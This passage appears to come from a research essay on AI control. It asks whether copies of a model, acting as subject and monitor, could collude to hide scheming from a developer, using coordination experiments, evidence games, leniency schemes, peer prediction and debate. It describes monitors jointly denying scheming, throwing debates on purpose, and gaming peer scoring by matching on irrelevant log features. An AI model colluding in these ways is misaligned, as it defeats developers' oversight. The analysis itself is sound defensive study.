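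Models and developers may find different answers obvious. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people trying to guess a partner's choice mostly chose 2000. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the coordination score in Nottingham was 0.87 lower than for people alone. A developer who wants to avoid asking about the obvious false story might therefore guess the wrong one.

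More reasoning did not help the GPT-oss models coordinate, and sometimes it made them worse at it. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. With the prompt about local culture and a high level of reasoning, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league. Evidently, a long chain of reasoning can also lead a model away from the obvious answer.

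Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict, as they would if each witness preferred a story that blamed the other. Two players separately decide who should get each of several disks on a board. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Pairs of people earned about 51 points in total. When GPT-oss-120B was paired with people's recorded choices, the total was about 61, and with the smaller GPT-oss-20B it was about 47. More reasoning again made no consistent difference.

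### Copies that know they face copies

Sinishaw and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of the subject and the monitor. They told each of 13 models that its counterpart was running the same model, showed it a payoff table, and asked it to maximize its own reward. The copies played one round with no messages or shared memory. Two of the models were commercial, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other eleven were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination.

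On their scale, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Zero is the score of the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, which is a low baseline. If two players had to pick the same one of ten equally good actions, choosing at random would score 0, and matching 64% of the time would score about 0.6. Schelling's players would have scored about 0.2 in the version of heads or tails with unequal prizes.

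| Game | What the copies need to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both take a risky cooperative action | Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate, although each gains by defecting | Most open-weight models scored 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Chicken | Avoid both holding firm | Open-weight models ranged from −0.21 to 0.76, most near 0 |
| Battle of the sexes | Match, although they prefer different matches | Mixed, with Gemma 4 e4B at −0.88 |
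| Anti-coordination | Choose different actions | Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 |

The two commercial models did best. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, and 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which were the prisoner's dilemma, battle of the sexes and a game about contributing to a shared benefit. Among the open-weight models, size did not predict success.

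The copies did well when they had to make the same choice, as witnesses telling a shared false story would, but badly when they had to make different choices. Copies that reason identically from the same information have no reason to take different roles. A lie might therefore be harder for them if it requires the subject and the monitor to play different parts. However, the two commercial models did much better at such games, and each copy could be given a prompt that specifies its part.

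Pairs did not find it harder to match when they had more actions to choose from. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged between 0.77 and 1 at every game size from two to ten actions. The developer should not infer too much from this about whether copies would settle on the same false story, because a payoff table can point both copies to the same action, and there is no such table for ten plausible explanations of a changed file.

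Sinishaw and colleagues link the good results in matching games to superrationality, but their design cannot isolate it because they told every model that it was facing a copy, leaving no uninformed models for comparison. Copies would also match if they chose the most salient option or simply processed the question in similar ways. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is stronger evidence, because defecting has a higher payoff, but a model that training had made generally cooperative would also cooperate.

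Larger groups did much worse. The eleven open-weight models also played games between two teams, with four to six copies in all. With two actions to choose from, only DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B stood out, and each scored only 0.13 in the team version of the coordination game. With three actions, Gemma 4 e4B's score in that game fell to −0.12, and most models scored below zero in nearly every game. This fits the matching formula, in which each additional witness makes a common story less likely. But the two commercial models did not play the team games because of the cost, so the results do not show how well the strongest models would coordinate in groups of four or more.

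## Checkable evidence and costly lies

Copies can easily give the same denial because it has no downside for them and the developer cannot check it. Holding checkable evidence limits what they can achieve by colluding, and so does a downside to lying, such as the work of forging a log.

### When silence counts as a confession

Suppose that the witnesses for a harmless subject can always prove that it is harmless, and that the developer knows this. The subject and the monitor both want deployment. If neither shows the proof, the developer concludes that the subject is scheming and does not deploy it. Witnesses for a harmless subject therefore show the proof, while those for a scheming subject have none. Collusion does not change this result, because the witnesses cannot fabricate proof, and agreeing to withhold it would prevent the deployment they want.

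The same reasoning works on a graded scale. Suppose the right level of access is equally likely to be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, and both witnesses want as much access as possible. If they never proved anything, the developer would grant the average, ⅜. Witnesses who know that the right level is ¾ do better by proving it. Silence then leaves only 0, ¼ and ½, which average ¼, so witnesses who know that the level is ½ prove it too. That leaves 0 and ¼, which average ⅛, so witnesses who know that the level is ¼ also prove it. Only witnesses who know that the level is 0 stay silent, and the developer grants them nothing.

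Economists call this unravelling. Gieczewski and Titova trace it to two papers from 1981, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. Both papers study a single sender, so the result also applies to colluding witnesses, who are in effect a single sender.

With opposed witnesses, the developer does not need to distrust silence, because whatever the truth is, one of them has an incentive to reveal it. Milgrom and John Roberts studied this kind of competition in 1986. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, show that when reports are fully checkable, two opposed witnesses lead the receiver to the right decision in every equilibrium.

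In experiments, senders reveal less information than the theory of unraveling predicts. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, cite a 2021 experiment by Jin and colleagues in which senders who could either report the truth or say nothing withheld some of the information. In a similar 2021 experiment by Sheth, competition between senders led them to reveal significantly more, but still not everything.

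For a developer worried about scheming, the bigger problem is that it is hard to imagine a document that proves the absence of a hidden goal, since a scheming subject also behaves well under observation. Proof of scheming is easier to imagine, for example a log of the subject sabotaging a test. Witnesses that want the subject deployed will withhold such a log, but the developer can't infer scheming from their silence, because witnesses for a harmless subject have no such log and are silent too.

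### When proof exists only some of the time

The developer therefore needs witnesses that want to expose scheming, and even these may have found nothing. Suppose that if the subject is scheming, each monitor holds proof with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If the subject is harmless, no proof exists. A monitor that wants exposure shows proof whenever it has it, so it stays silent about a scheming subject 40% of the time and about a harmless one always. After one such silence, the probability of scheming is

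0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9.1%.

This is less than half of the prior but still above the 5% limit. If two monitors are silent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 replaces 0.4 in the formula, and the probability falls to 3.8%.

| Witnesses who stay silent | Chance of this silence if the subject is scheming | Probability of scheming afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor that wants exposure | 40% | 9.1% |
| Two such monitors with independent chances of proof | 16% | 3.8% |
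| Two such monitors that have read the same logs | 40% | 9.1% |
| Any number of witnesses that collude to hide proof | 100% | 20% |

Only the second row allows deployment. The subject cannot be one of that row's two witnesses, because a scheming subject would withhold the proof. The developer therefore needs two monitors besides the subject, and both must prefer exposure.

The third row matters for copies, which often have the same access. If two monitors have read exactly the same logs, either both hold proof or neither does, so the second monitor's silence adds no information. Partial overlap weakens the evidence from the second silence nearly as much. Suppose the second monitor's evidence is the same as the first's with probability c and independent otherwise. The chance that neither holds proof of a scheming subject's conduct is then 0.4 × (c + 0.4 × (1 − c)), or 0.16 + 0.24c. Deployment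 requires this chance to be below about 0.21 (1 divided by 4.75), so c has to be below about 21%.

This problem comes from shared access and has little to do with shared weights. If a model reliably exposes scheming, two copies of it could be as good as two unrelated models, provided the developer gave the copies different logs to read and they did not overlook the same kinds of clue.

Collusion is harder to deal with. Let k be the probability that two monitors with independent evidence would jointly hide proof of scheming. They then stay silent about a scheming subject with probability k + 0.16 × (1 − k), and the developer can deploy only if k is below about 6%. Adding monitors can reduce the chance of silence, but never below the probability that all of them would collude. If that probability is above 21%, their silence cannot justify deployment, however many monitors the developer adds.

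When proof is rarer, the developer needs more monitors even if they are all trustworthy. Five monitors have to be silent before the developer can deploy if each has a 30% chance of holding proof, and fifteen if each has a 10% chance.

Collusion does no harm when the proof that witnesses may or may not have is proof in the subject's favour. Suppose that each of two witnesses for a harmless subject has an independent 60% chance of holding proof that it is harmless. Colluding copies want the subject deployed, so they show this proof whenever either of them has it, which happens in 84% of cases where the subject is harmless. If they show nothing, the probability that the subject is scheming rises to 61%, and the developer holds it back. The developer sometimes holds back a harmless subject but never deploys a scheming one, and it would learn no more from witnesses that were not colluding.

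### Evidence games and coalitions of types

With cheap talk, a developer gained a good deal from being able to make a binding promise. Hart, Kremer and Perry showed in 2017 that such promises can be unnecessary when the sender has evidence. They studied evidence games, in which the sender wants the same thing whatever the truth is and chooses how much of its evidence to show. To choose among equilibria, they assume that the sender leans towards the truth, showing all its evidence when it would gain nothing by hiding some. In the resulting equilibrium, the receiver does as well as if it had committed to a policy in advance.

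If colluding copies pool their documents and want as much access as possible whatever the state is, they are in effect one such sender, so the result should hold for them too. The developer would do just as well without being able to commit in advance, although it would still not see the evidence that the copies prefer to hide.

Gieczewski and Titova supply a test of whether this equilibrium treats silence reasonably. The coalitions in their test are sets of one sender's possible types, not groups of witnesses. A type is one of the situations the sender might be in, such as being harmless with proof, harmless without proof, or scheming.

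An equilibrium fails the test if some set of types could credibly announce a change of message that would make all of them better off once the receiver correctly inferred which types were making it. The announcement is credible if no other type that would like to join in can produce the same evidence. One can construct the surviving equilibria by finding the highest payoff that any set of types can secure for itself, removing those types, and repeating with the rest.

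In the deployment decision, the harmless type with proof is separated out first because it can secure deployment. The harmless type without proof would like to distinguish itself from the scheming type, but the scheming type can send every message it can send, so the developer deploys neither. The developer's suspicion of an AI that offers no proof therefore passes the test.

In one of Gieczewski and Titova's examples, a voter's suspicion of silence fails to make a politician reveal the truth. The politician, a centrist, knows which of two equally likely states holds, and can prove it or stay silent. The voter chooses between the politician and two challengers, each of whom suits one of the states. The voter gets 1 from the right challenger, 0 from the wrong one and 0.9 from the politician, who only wants to stay in office. Proof of either state would lead the voter to elect a challenger,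 so the politician prefers silence in both. The voter can still learn the truth in equilibrium, but only by treating silence as at least 90% likely to come from one particular state, although the politician has the same reason to be silent in the other. The politician could credibly announce that it will be silent either way, and the only equilibrium that survives the test is the one in which it stays silent and is re-elected.

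Silence is therefore suspicious only if some type would have had a reason to speak. Gieczewski and Titova note that some games have no equilibrium that passes their test. In evidence games, however, every outcome selected by Hart, Kremer and Perry's assumption passes it.

### When a lie has a price

Many reports fall between cheap talk and proof because a witness can falsify them, but a bigger lie costs the witness more. The cost might be the work of fabricating data, damage to a reputation or a penalty for being caught. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, Vaccari studies such reports and asks which way of questioning witnesses leads to the right decision without anyone spending resources on lies.

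Let the state now be a safety margin. The developer should deploy the subject if the margin is zero or more and hold it back if the margin is negative. The witnesses know the margin, and each reports a number. Following Vaccari's courtroom example, suppose each witness gains 1 from the decision it prefers and loses the distance between its report and the truth. A witness that sees a margin of −0.3 and reports 0.2 loses 0.5. A lie of more than 1 is never worth telling. Vaccari calls the furthest report a witness could make without losing more than it gains its reach, so the reach of a witness that wants deployment is the true margin plus 1.

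A developer that trusts a single witness gets the wrong answer whenever the margin is between −1 and 0. If the margin is −0.3, for example, the subject reports 0.2, losing 0.5 for the lie but gaining 1.

Suppose the developer questions the subject and a monitor with the same bias separately, and deploys only if they report the same number and it is not negative. Neither can gain by lying if the other tells the truth. But if the true margin is −0.3, both can report 0.2 and each comes out 0.5 ahead. If one told the truth instead, it would avoid the 0.5 loss from lying but miss out on deployment, which is worth 1, so the joint lie is self-enforcing.

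Colluding copies can lie to get a moderately unsafe subject deployed, but not a very unsafe one. When the margin is below −1, every lie that could secure deployment costs them more than they gain from it.

Questioning in turn witnesses who are biased in the same direction, and letting each hear the earlier reports, does not stop the joint lie either. The subject falsely reports 0.2, and the monitor then reports 0.2 too, because matching reports secure deployment.

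Opposed witnesses who report separately cannot both be truthful in equilibrium, even without collusion. Suppose the subject reports 0.2 and the monitor, which wants the subject held back, reports −0.2. If the developer responds to this disagreement by holding the subject back, the monitor can create it by reporting −0.2 when the true margin is 0.2, at a cost of 0.4. If the developer deploys instead, the subject can create it by reporting 0.2 when the true margin is −0.2, at the same cost. Either way, one of them can profit by lying. With more witnesses on each side, a truthful equilibrium may exist, but each side can lie as a group, which brings back the same problem.

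### The burden of proof

The arrangement that works, which Vaccari calls public advocacy, is to question two opposed witnesses in turn and let the second hear the first. The subject speaks first and the monitor second. If the subject reports a negative margin, it has spoken against its own interest, so the developer doesn't deploy it and doesn't need to hear more. If the subject reports a margin of zero or more, the developer deploys it unless the monitor meets a burden of proof.

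An honest contradiction does not meet this burden. If the monitor could block deployment by reporting −0.3, it would do so even when the true margin was 0.2, since the lie would cost only 0.5. The developer must therefore demand a report so low that sending it would leave the monitor worse off if the subject deserved deployment. With the costs above, that report is −1, because at any margin above zero it costs the monitor more than the 1 it would gain.

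| True margin | Subject reports | Monitor's cost of reporting −1 | Monitor's best reply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | The truth | Deploy |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | The truth | Hold back |
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −1 | Hold back |

In the last row, lying would cost the subject 0.5 and achieve nothing, so the subject does not lie. The monitor therefore never has to exaggerate, and both witnesses tell the truth at no cost. The developer could also lighten the monitor's burden by requiring only a report that would be too costly to make if the subject's claim were true. Against a claim of 0.2, that report is −0.8, which costs the monitor 0.5 when the true margin is −0.3.

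The subject and the monitor have to report in turn because the monitor needs to know whether the subject has lied, but either can go first. If they reported separately, the monitor would have to send −1 as a precaution whenever the margin was slightly negative, and take the penalty for it. In Krishna and Morgan's cheap-talk model, by contrast, even opposed experts revealed the whole truth only when they could rebut each other.

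This equilibrium is also strong, because opposed witnesses again have no joint lie that helps both. But witnesses in Vaccari's model cannot pay each other. If they could, a subject with much more at stake than the monitor could presumably pay the monitor enough to cooperate.

No other arrangement both produces truthful reports and resists collusion when each witness speaks once and the developer chooses only whom to question and whether the witnesses hear each other. Vaccari concludes that an organisation without two opposed experts cannot get the full-information result in this way. This applies to a developer whose only witnesses are copies with a shared goal.

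The developer also has to know what each witness stands to gain and what it loses by lying, because the burden of proof depends on both. If the monitor gained 2 from holding the subject back, a report of −1 would no longer prove anything.

### Why two actions matter, and what happens when lies are free

Public advocacy is the only solution partly because the developer has just two actions. When the reports conflict, deploying suits the subject and holding back suits the monitor, so the developer can't punish both. Vaccari calls this a form of limited liability. If the developer had a third option that both witnesses disliked, it could also get truthful reports by questioning opposed witnesses separately, as it did earlier by granting an extreme level of access. Public advocacy needs no binding promise, but a threat of extreme action may need one, Vaccari notes in a 2025 draft, because the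 developer would rather not carry out the threat once the witnesses disagree.

Extra actions do not help against copies that lie together. Their reports match, so there is no disagreement to punish.

A remark in the same draft about costless lying is too strong as it stands. Vaccari writes that if misreporting costs nothing, no equilibrium conveys any information in states where every witness disagrees with the receiver about what to do. But the yes-or-no version of the lower-report rule, which requires two denials for deployment, has an equilibrium in which both witnesses confess whenever the subject is scheming, even though both want deployment and lying costs them nothing.

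The version Vaccari published in January 2026 restricts the claim to coalition-proof equilibria, which removes the contradiction. The equilibrium with two confessions exists, but it is not coalition-proof, because the two senders can deviate to a joint denial. Public advocacy also fails when lying is costless, because a liar can then make any report and the second speaker cannot meet a burden of proof.

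### What a sceptical developer can learn from colluding copies

Witnesses that collude perfectly can still be informative if lying is costly. Sanesi and Vaccari compare costly lying by one sender with costly lying by two opposed senders. The one-sender case is the natural model for a group of AI copies with the same goal.

Suppose the subject in the previous example is equally likely to have a positive or negative margin of any given size. The developer announces no rule, but in equilibrium it accepts only claims at or above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, every subject with a margin between −0.5 and 0.5 reports 0.5, because exaggerating by up to 1 is worthwhile. The developer then deploys some subjects with margins as low as −0.5. If the threshold is 1, a subject with a negative margin would have to exaggerate by more than 1 to reach it, so it doesn't try. Subjects with margins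 between 0 and 1 exaggerate and report 1. The developer makes the right decision every time, although many of the reports it acts on are false.

The same threshold works for two colluding copies if the developer requires both to report at least 1. Each copy would have to incur a lying cost of more than 1 to help an unsafe subject pass.

There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, Sanesi and Vaccari find that both thresholds, and every threshold between them, can be equilibria, and that a demanding standard test for implausible beliefs doesn't eliminate any of them under fairly general conditions. Second, the stricter criterion they propose selects the threshold of 0.5, the least informative in the range. This criterion assumes that the receiver might slightly misread a report and so should not treat a popular claim much more favourably than nearby ones. A developer that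 could commit to a threshold of 1 would avoid the problem.

The more serious difficulty is that the right threshold depends on how much the witnesses value deployment. If a scheming subject gains 3 from deployment instead of 1, it is willing to exaggerate its margin by up to 3, so a threshold of 1 lets through margins as low as −2. The developer does not know the subject's hidden goal or how much deployment would advance it. A very high threshold would be safer, but harmless subjects with less to gain from deployment would no longer exaggerate enough to meet it, and the developer would hold them back.

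### Whether an opposed witness improves the decision

Adding a witness with opposed interests can help or hurt a receiver who already hears from one witness with lying costs, even when the two report separately. By Sanesi and Vaccari's criterion, the receiver gains from the second witness if the two have symmetric stakes and lying costs, or if the second witness's lying costs are high enough. As those costs rise, the errors the second witness causes disappear, but it still restrains the first. But a sufficiently sceptical receiver can learn more from one witness than from two competing ones.

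The problem with separate reports is that the witnesses exaggerate against each other. Vaccari (2021) shows in *Competition in Signaling* that when two opposed witnesses report at the same time, some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. In some of these equilibria, the receiver still learns enough to decide correctly every time, which may satisfy a developer that does not mind the witnesses' misreporting costs. But these equilibria depend on the receiver's beliefs changing abruptly between similar reports, and they fail Battaglini's test with small observation errors.

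In the equilibria that Vaccari finds more plausible, each witness sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates by an unpredictable amount. Both tell the truth when the state is extreme. If their stakes and costs are the same, the receiver follows whichever report is more extreme, and is sometimes wrong when the state is near zero.

Albertazzi and colleagues tested separate questioning in an experiment where groups of three people played 30 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually within about 25 of zero, and showed it to two senders. A decision-maker then guessed whether the number was negative ("red") or positive ("black"). One sender always wanted the guess to be black, and the other always wanted red. Senders could report a false number, but they lost 25/3 points for every unit it differed from the true one. In one version only the first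 sender reported, and in the other both reported privately.

The second sender did not improve decisions on average. Total spending on lies roughly doubled, since each sender spent about as much as the lone sender had, but senders misled the decision-maker much less often relative to what they spent. In both versions, decision-makers learned less than in the most informative equilibrium, where they would always have guessed correctly, but more than in the uninformative ones. They sometimes trusted false reports and sometimes doubted true ones. Because the two senders reported privately, the experiment did not test public advocacy, in which the second sender could have answered the first.

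## Arrangements that give witnesses a reason to expose each other

If witnesses share a goal, a developer could try to change their incentives so that at least one of them gains more by exposing a joint lie than by joining it. Competition authorities use this approach against cartels.

### Rewards for breaking a joint lie

The United States guarantees amnesty from criminal prosecution to the first firm that confesses to a cartel, and the European Union has a similar policy. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the European policy worked on a cartel of truck manufacturers. MAN revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco cooperated later, and the European Commission reduced their fines according to how soon and how much they helped.

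Suppose the subject is scheming, and it and the monitor both plan to deny it. A successful joint lie is worth V to the monitor, the developer offers a reward R for exposing the subject, and the monitor thinks the subject will keep to the lie with probability q. If the monitor lies too, it gets V with probability q and otherwise nothing. It therefore does better by exposing the subject when

R > qV.

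If V is 10, a monitor that is 90% sure of the subject needs a reward above 9, while one that is 30% sure needs a reward above 3. Making the same offer to the subject may lower q, because the monitor then has to consider that the subject might accept it.

Penalties reduce the reward needed to get a witness to confess. Suppose a witness gains V if both keep lying and loses F if it lies while the other confesses. If it thinks the other will keep lying with probability q, lying is worth qV − (1 − q)F. With V at 10 and F at 20, this is negative whenever q is below two-thirds, so a witness with that much doubt about its partner would confess in exchange for immunity alone. Immunity would not be enough for a witness that is certain its partner will keep lying, because it expects no penalty.

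Copies may be unusually certain of what the other will do. Suppose the monitor reasons superrationally and believes the subject will make the same choice, and that only the first to confess gets the reward R while the other is penalized. If both lie, the monitor gets 10. If both confess, it has an even chance of being first, so it gets (R − 20)/2 on average. Confessing is then better only if R is above 40. The race to confess helps break up cartels, but it makes confession less attractive to these copies because each expects to lose half the time. If the developer rewarded both in full, any reward above 10 would be enough.

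The developer also has to verify accusations, or the monitor might accuse a harmless subject for the reward. Suppose an accusation always blocks deployment, but the monitor gets the reward, R, only if a check confirms the accusation. The check confirms 60% of true accusations and 5% of false ones. If V is 10 and q is 90%, the monitor gains from a true accusation when 0.6R is more than 9, so R must be above 15. It gains from a false one only when 0.05R is more than the 10 it would get from deployment, so R must be above 200. Any reward between 15 and 200 therefore encourages true accusations but not false ones. Without a check, the range shrinks to between 9 and 10, and it disappears if the monitor is certain that the subject will lie. A monitor that gains nothing from deployment would make false accusations for any reward, so the developer would have to penalise accusations that fail the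 check.

All of this assumes that the monitor values the reward for its own sake. A copy that cares only about the common goal gains nothing from a higher score or a longer run unless these advance the goal. The developer could offer something useful for almost any goal, such as computing time, but the copies would accept only if it helped their goal more than deploying the subject would. The developer would then be giving a scheming system something it valued more than deployment.

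Immunity is also harder to grant to a copy than to a firm. The Commission could fine Daimler and spare MAN, but a developer can't retire the subject's weights and spare a monitor that runs on the same weights. Idowu and colleagues raise a related problem with sanctions in general. Developers can copy, modify and restart AI agents at almost no cost, and there is no agreed point at which a punished agent becomes a new one.

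They nevertheless propose leniency for AI agents. The first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape punishment and keep or increase its payoff, while agents that reported later would earn less. The experimental result they describe comes from a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues, which tested penalties without leniency. Simple learning algorithms set prices for competing platforms and reliably learned to collude. When the researchers penalized an algorithm for pricing above the market average by reducing its reward, collusion fell sharply, and it approached zero as the penalty grew. But these algorithms had no goal apart from the reward the researchers were adjusting, so the result does not show that a penalty would deter a system with a hidden goal.

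### Scoring reports against each other

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding witnesses when the developer has no way to check their reports against the truth. Each witness's reward depends on how its report relates to the others' reports. The simplest version rewards two witnesses whenever they agree, but both can then earn the maximum reward by always answering "harmless".

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to remove this reward for blind agreement. Their method requires each witness to judge several cases. A witness gains a point if its answer on one case matches the other witness's answer on that case, and loses a point if its answer on a second case matches the other's answer on a third. If both witnesses always say "harmless", each gains one point and loses one, so they earn nothing.

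Suppose half of the subjects are scheming, and each witness judges correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two honest witnesses agree on the same case when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Their answers on different cases match half of the time, so their average score is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32.

| How both witnesses answer | Match on the same case | Match on different cases | Average score |
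|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| The opposite of what they believe | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Always "harmless" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| By tossing separate coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "Scheming" if the log has an even number of lines | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives the witnesses a higher score. Their model assumes that a witness that makes no effort can only guess. That assumption fails in the last row of the table, where both witnesses can see the number of lines in a log. The line count has nothing to do with scheming, but it varies from case to case just as a real judgment would. If one witness bases its reports on the line count, the other does best by doing the same. In the running example, where 20% of subjects are scheming, the score for honesty falls to about 0.20, while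 the score for counting lines stays at 0.50.

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that no peer-prediction rule can avoid this problem without using information about how the witnesses' observations are distributed. Reports alone are not enough to determine whether witnesses are reporting the quality the developer cares about or some irrelevant feature. In the paper's example, students who grade each other's essays could coordinate on length or grammatical errors. The paper also notes that people reported truthfully in some experiments but colluded on uninformative answers in another.

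Gao and colleagues recommend comparing some of the reports with those of a trusted evaluator. Suppose the effort of careful judgment is equivalent to losing 0.02 points per case, and the evaluator is always right. On a checked case, an honest witness then scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 before subtracting that effort, while a witness that counts lines scores 0. If the developer uses the peer score on all other cases, witnesses do better by being honest than by counting lines only when the developer checks more than about 34% of cases. If the developer instead gives a fixed reward on unchecked cases, checking just over 5% is enough. Gao and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for the peer-prediction rules they examined. Comparing witnesses with each other makes the checks less effective because it gives them a reason to stay with the group.

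Gao and colleagues report that a grading system built on random checks worked well over three years in a large class, although Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed such checks as too wasteful.

A developer asking about scheming would need cases in which it already knew whether the subject was scheming, and witnesses that could not tell these cases from the rest. The witnesses would also have to care about the score. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) states that the theory assumes a report affects a witness only through its payment. This assumption excludes, for example, a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. It also excludes a monitor that wants the subject deployed.

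If such a monitor lied only about the case it cares about, its chance of matching an honest witness there would fall from 82% to 18%, and it would lose 0.64 points. If both witnesses reversed their answers on that case, they would match as often as before and lose no points.

### Tests of peer scoring on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to long written answers, which rarely match word for word. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how probable one witness's answer is before and after reading another's. The witness whose answer the expert reads scores the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. If reading the subject's answer triples the probability that the expert assigns to the monitor's answer, the subject scores log 3, or about 1.1.

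In their training experiment, they first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then generated answers to a large set of questions, ranked them by peer score, and trained the model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

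A weak expert was often better than a strong one at telling honest copies from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone relies more on testimony, so a misleading witness does more damage to the juror's prediction and gets a lower score. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on which models the researchers paired. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics and physics, barely in the humanities, and negatively on general knowledge.

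The experiment most relevant to collusion used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and varied how many had instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the three honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored better when two copies were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a copy that alone switched from honesty to deception generally lowered its score.

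That last result is encouraging only if the copies decide separately. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems deal with witnesses who deceive alone and that collusion remains an open problem. The copies in the experiment were also instructed to deceive, and had no goal that could conflict with getting a high score. Another test used a model that had learned from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people, and small experts again did well at detecting it. But the questions came from sources such as mathematics problems and school examinations, so the tests do not show how the method would work on copies that are honest about mathematics and lie only about scheming.

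In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had several witness models, with different weights and underlying systems, judge whether another model's answers were correct. They report that this improved accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods on standard question sets, and that models with about 7 billion parameters could match or outperform one with 65 billion.

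Their scoring rule counts how often two judges give each pair of answers, and rewards agreement that varies from case to case. With proportions in place of counts, the central quantity is

(both say yes × both say no) − (only the first says yes × only the second says yes).

Two honest judges who are each 90% accurate on a question with even odds score 0.41 × 0.41 − 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.16, and judges who always give the same answer score 0. Two judges who both follow an irrelevant feature that is present half the time score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so this rule has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, truthful reporting is best for each judge whatever the others do. Their proof cannot cover judges who share such a feature, because when one judge follows it, the other scores 0 by being honest and more than 0 by following it too.

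Chen and colleagues also keep each judge's behaviour close to a reference policy, such as one that reports truthfully. This is reasonable for correcting mistakes in models that are already roughly honest. But a developer that already had a truthful version of the monitor would need to guard against collusion much less.

### Assigning one copy to argue the other side

In a debate, the developer tells one copy to argue that the subject is harmless and another to argue that it is scheming, and rewards whichever persuades the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. Because only one side can win, debate appears to turn the two copies into opposed witnesses.

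Witnesses with opposed interests reveal nothing about a yes-or-no decision through cheap talk, meaning claims that nobody can check. *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022) proves a theorem which implies that this remains true even if the witnesses report to a trusted mediator, who then recommends an action, possibly at random. So even a perfectly fair judge learns nothing from debaters who can only make such claims.

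Debate helps the judge only if the judge can check the arguments or if lies are harder to defend than the truth. As shown earlier, opposed witnesses lead to the right decision when reports are fully checkable, and Vaccari's sequential procedure does the same when lying lowers a witness's payoff enough. For example, a critic in a debate about the subject might point to a particular line in a log, which the judge could then read.

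Some evidence suggests that debate helps. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, which found that debates between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which discussion among models improved factual accuracy. These results are about answering questions correctly, and they do not establish that a model would argue in earnest against a copy that shared its goal.

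Whether the critic would expose a scheming subject depends on what training has made the critic care about. Suppose it gains A from winning the debate and G from the deployment of a scheming subject that shares its goal. It tries to win only if A is greater than G. Training can increase A, but the developer does not know G, which is likely to be largest when deployment would be most dangerous. A critic could therefore try hard in ordinary debates, where G is small, and lose on purpose in a debate over a dangerous deployment.

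The developer can rely on the result only if the critic is unlikely to throw the debate to protect a scheming subject. Suppose a critic that tries to win exposes a scheming subject 90% of the time and never convinces the judge that a harmless one is scheming. The developer could then deploy after the critic lost only if the chance of the critic throwing the debate in this way was below about 12%.

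Copies that value each other's rewards as much as their own have even less incentive to expose each other in a debate. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, the total is zero whatever they argue, so neither copy has a stake in who wins. Even a slight interest in the common goal would then determine what they say.

### Deciding which witnesses may confer

So far the witnesses have all known whether the subject is scheming. If each has seen only part of the evidence, the developer can also influence their reports by deciding which of them may talk to each other. *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts* (Wolinsky, 1999; journal version 2002) studies experts whose preferences are similar but very different from the decision-maker's. The experts reveal nothing useful if they cannot talk to each other and the decision-maker cannot make binding promises. The decision-maker can learn more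 by dividing them into groups that confer internally, sometimes even more than by letting all of them confer.

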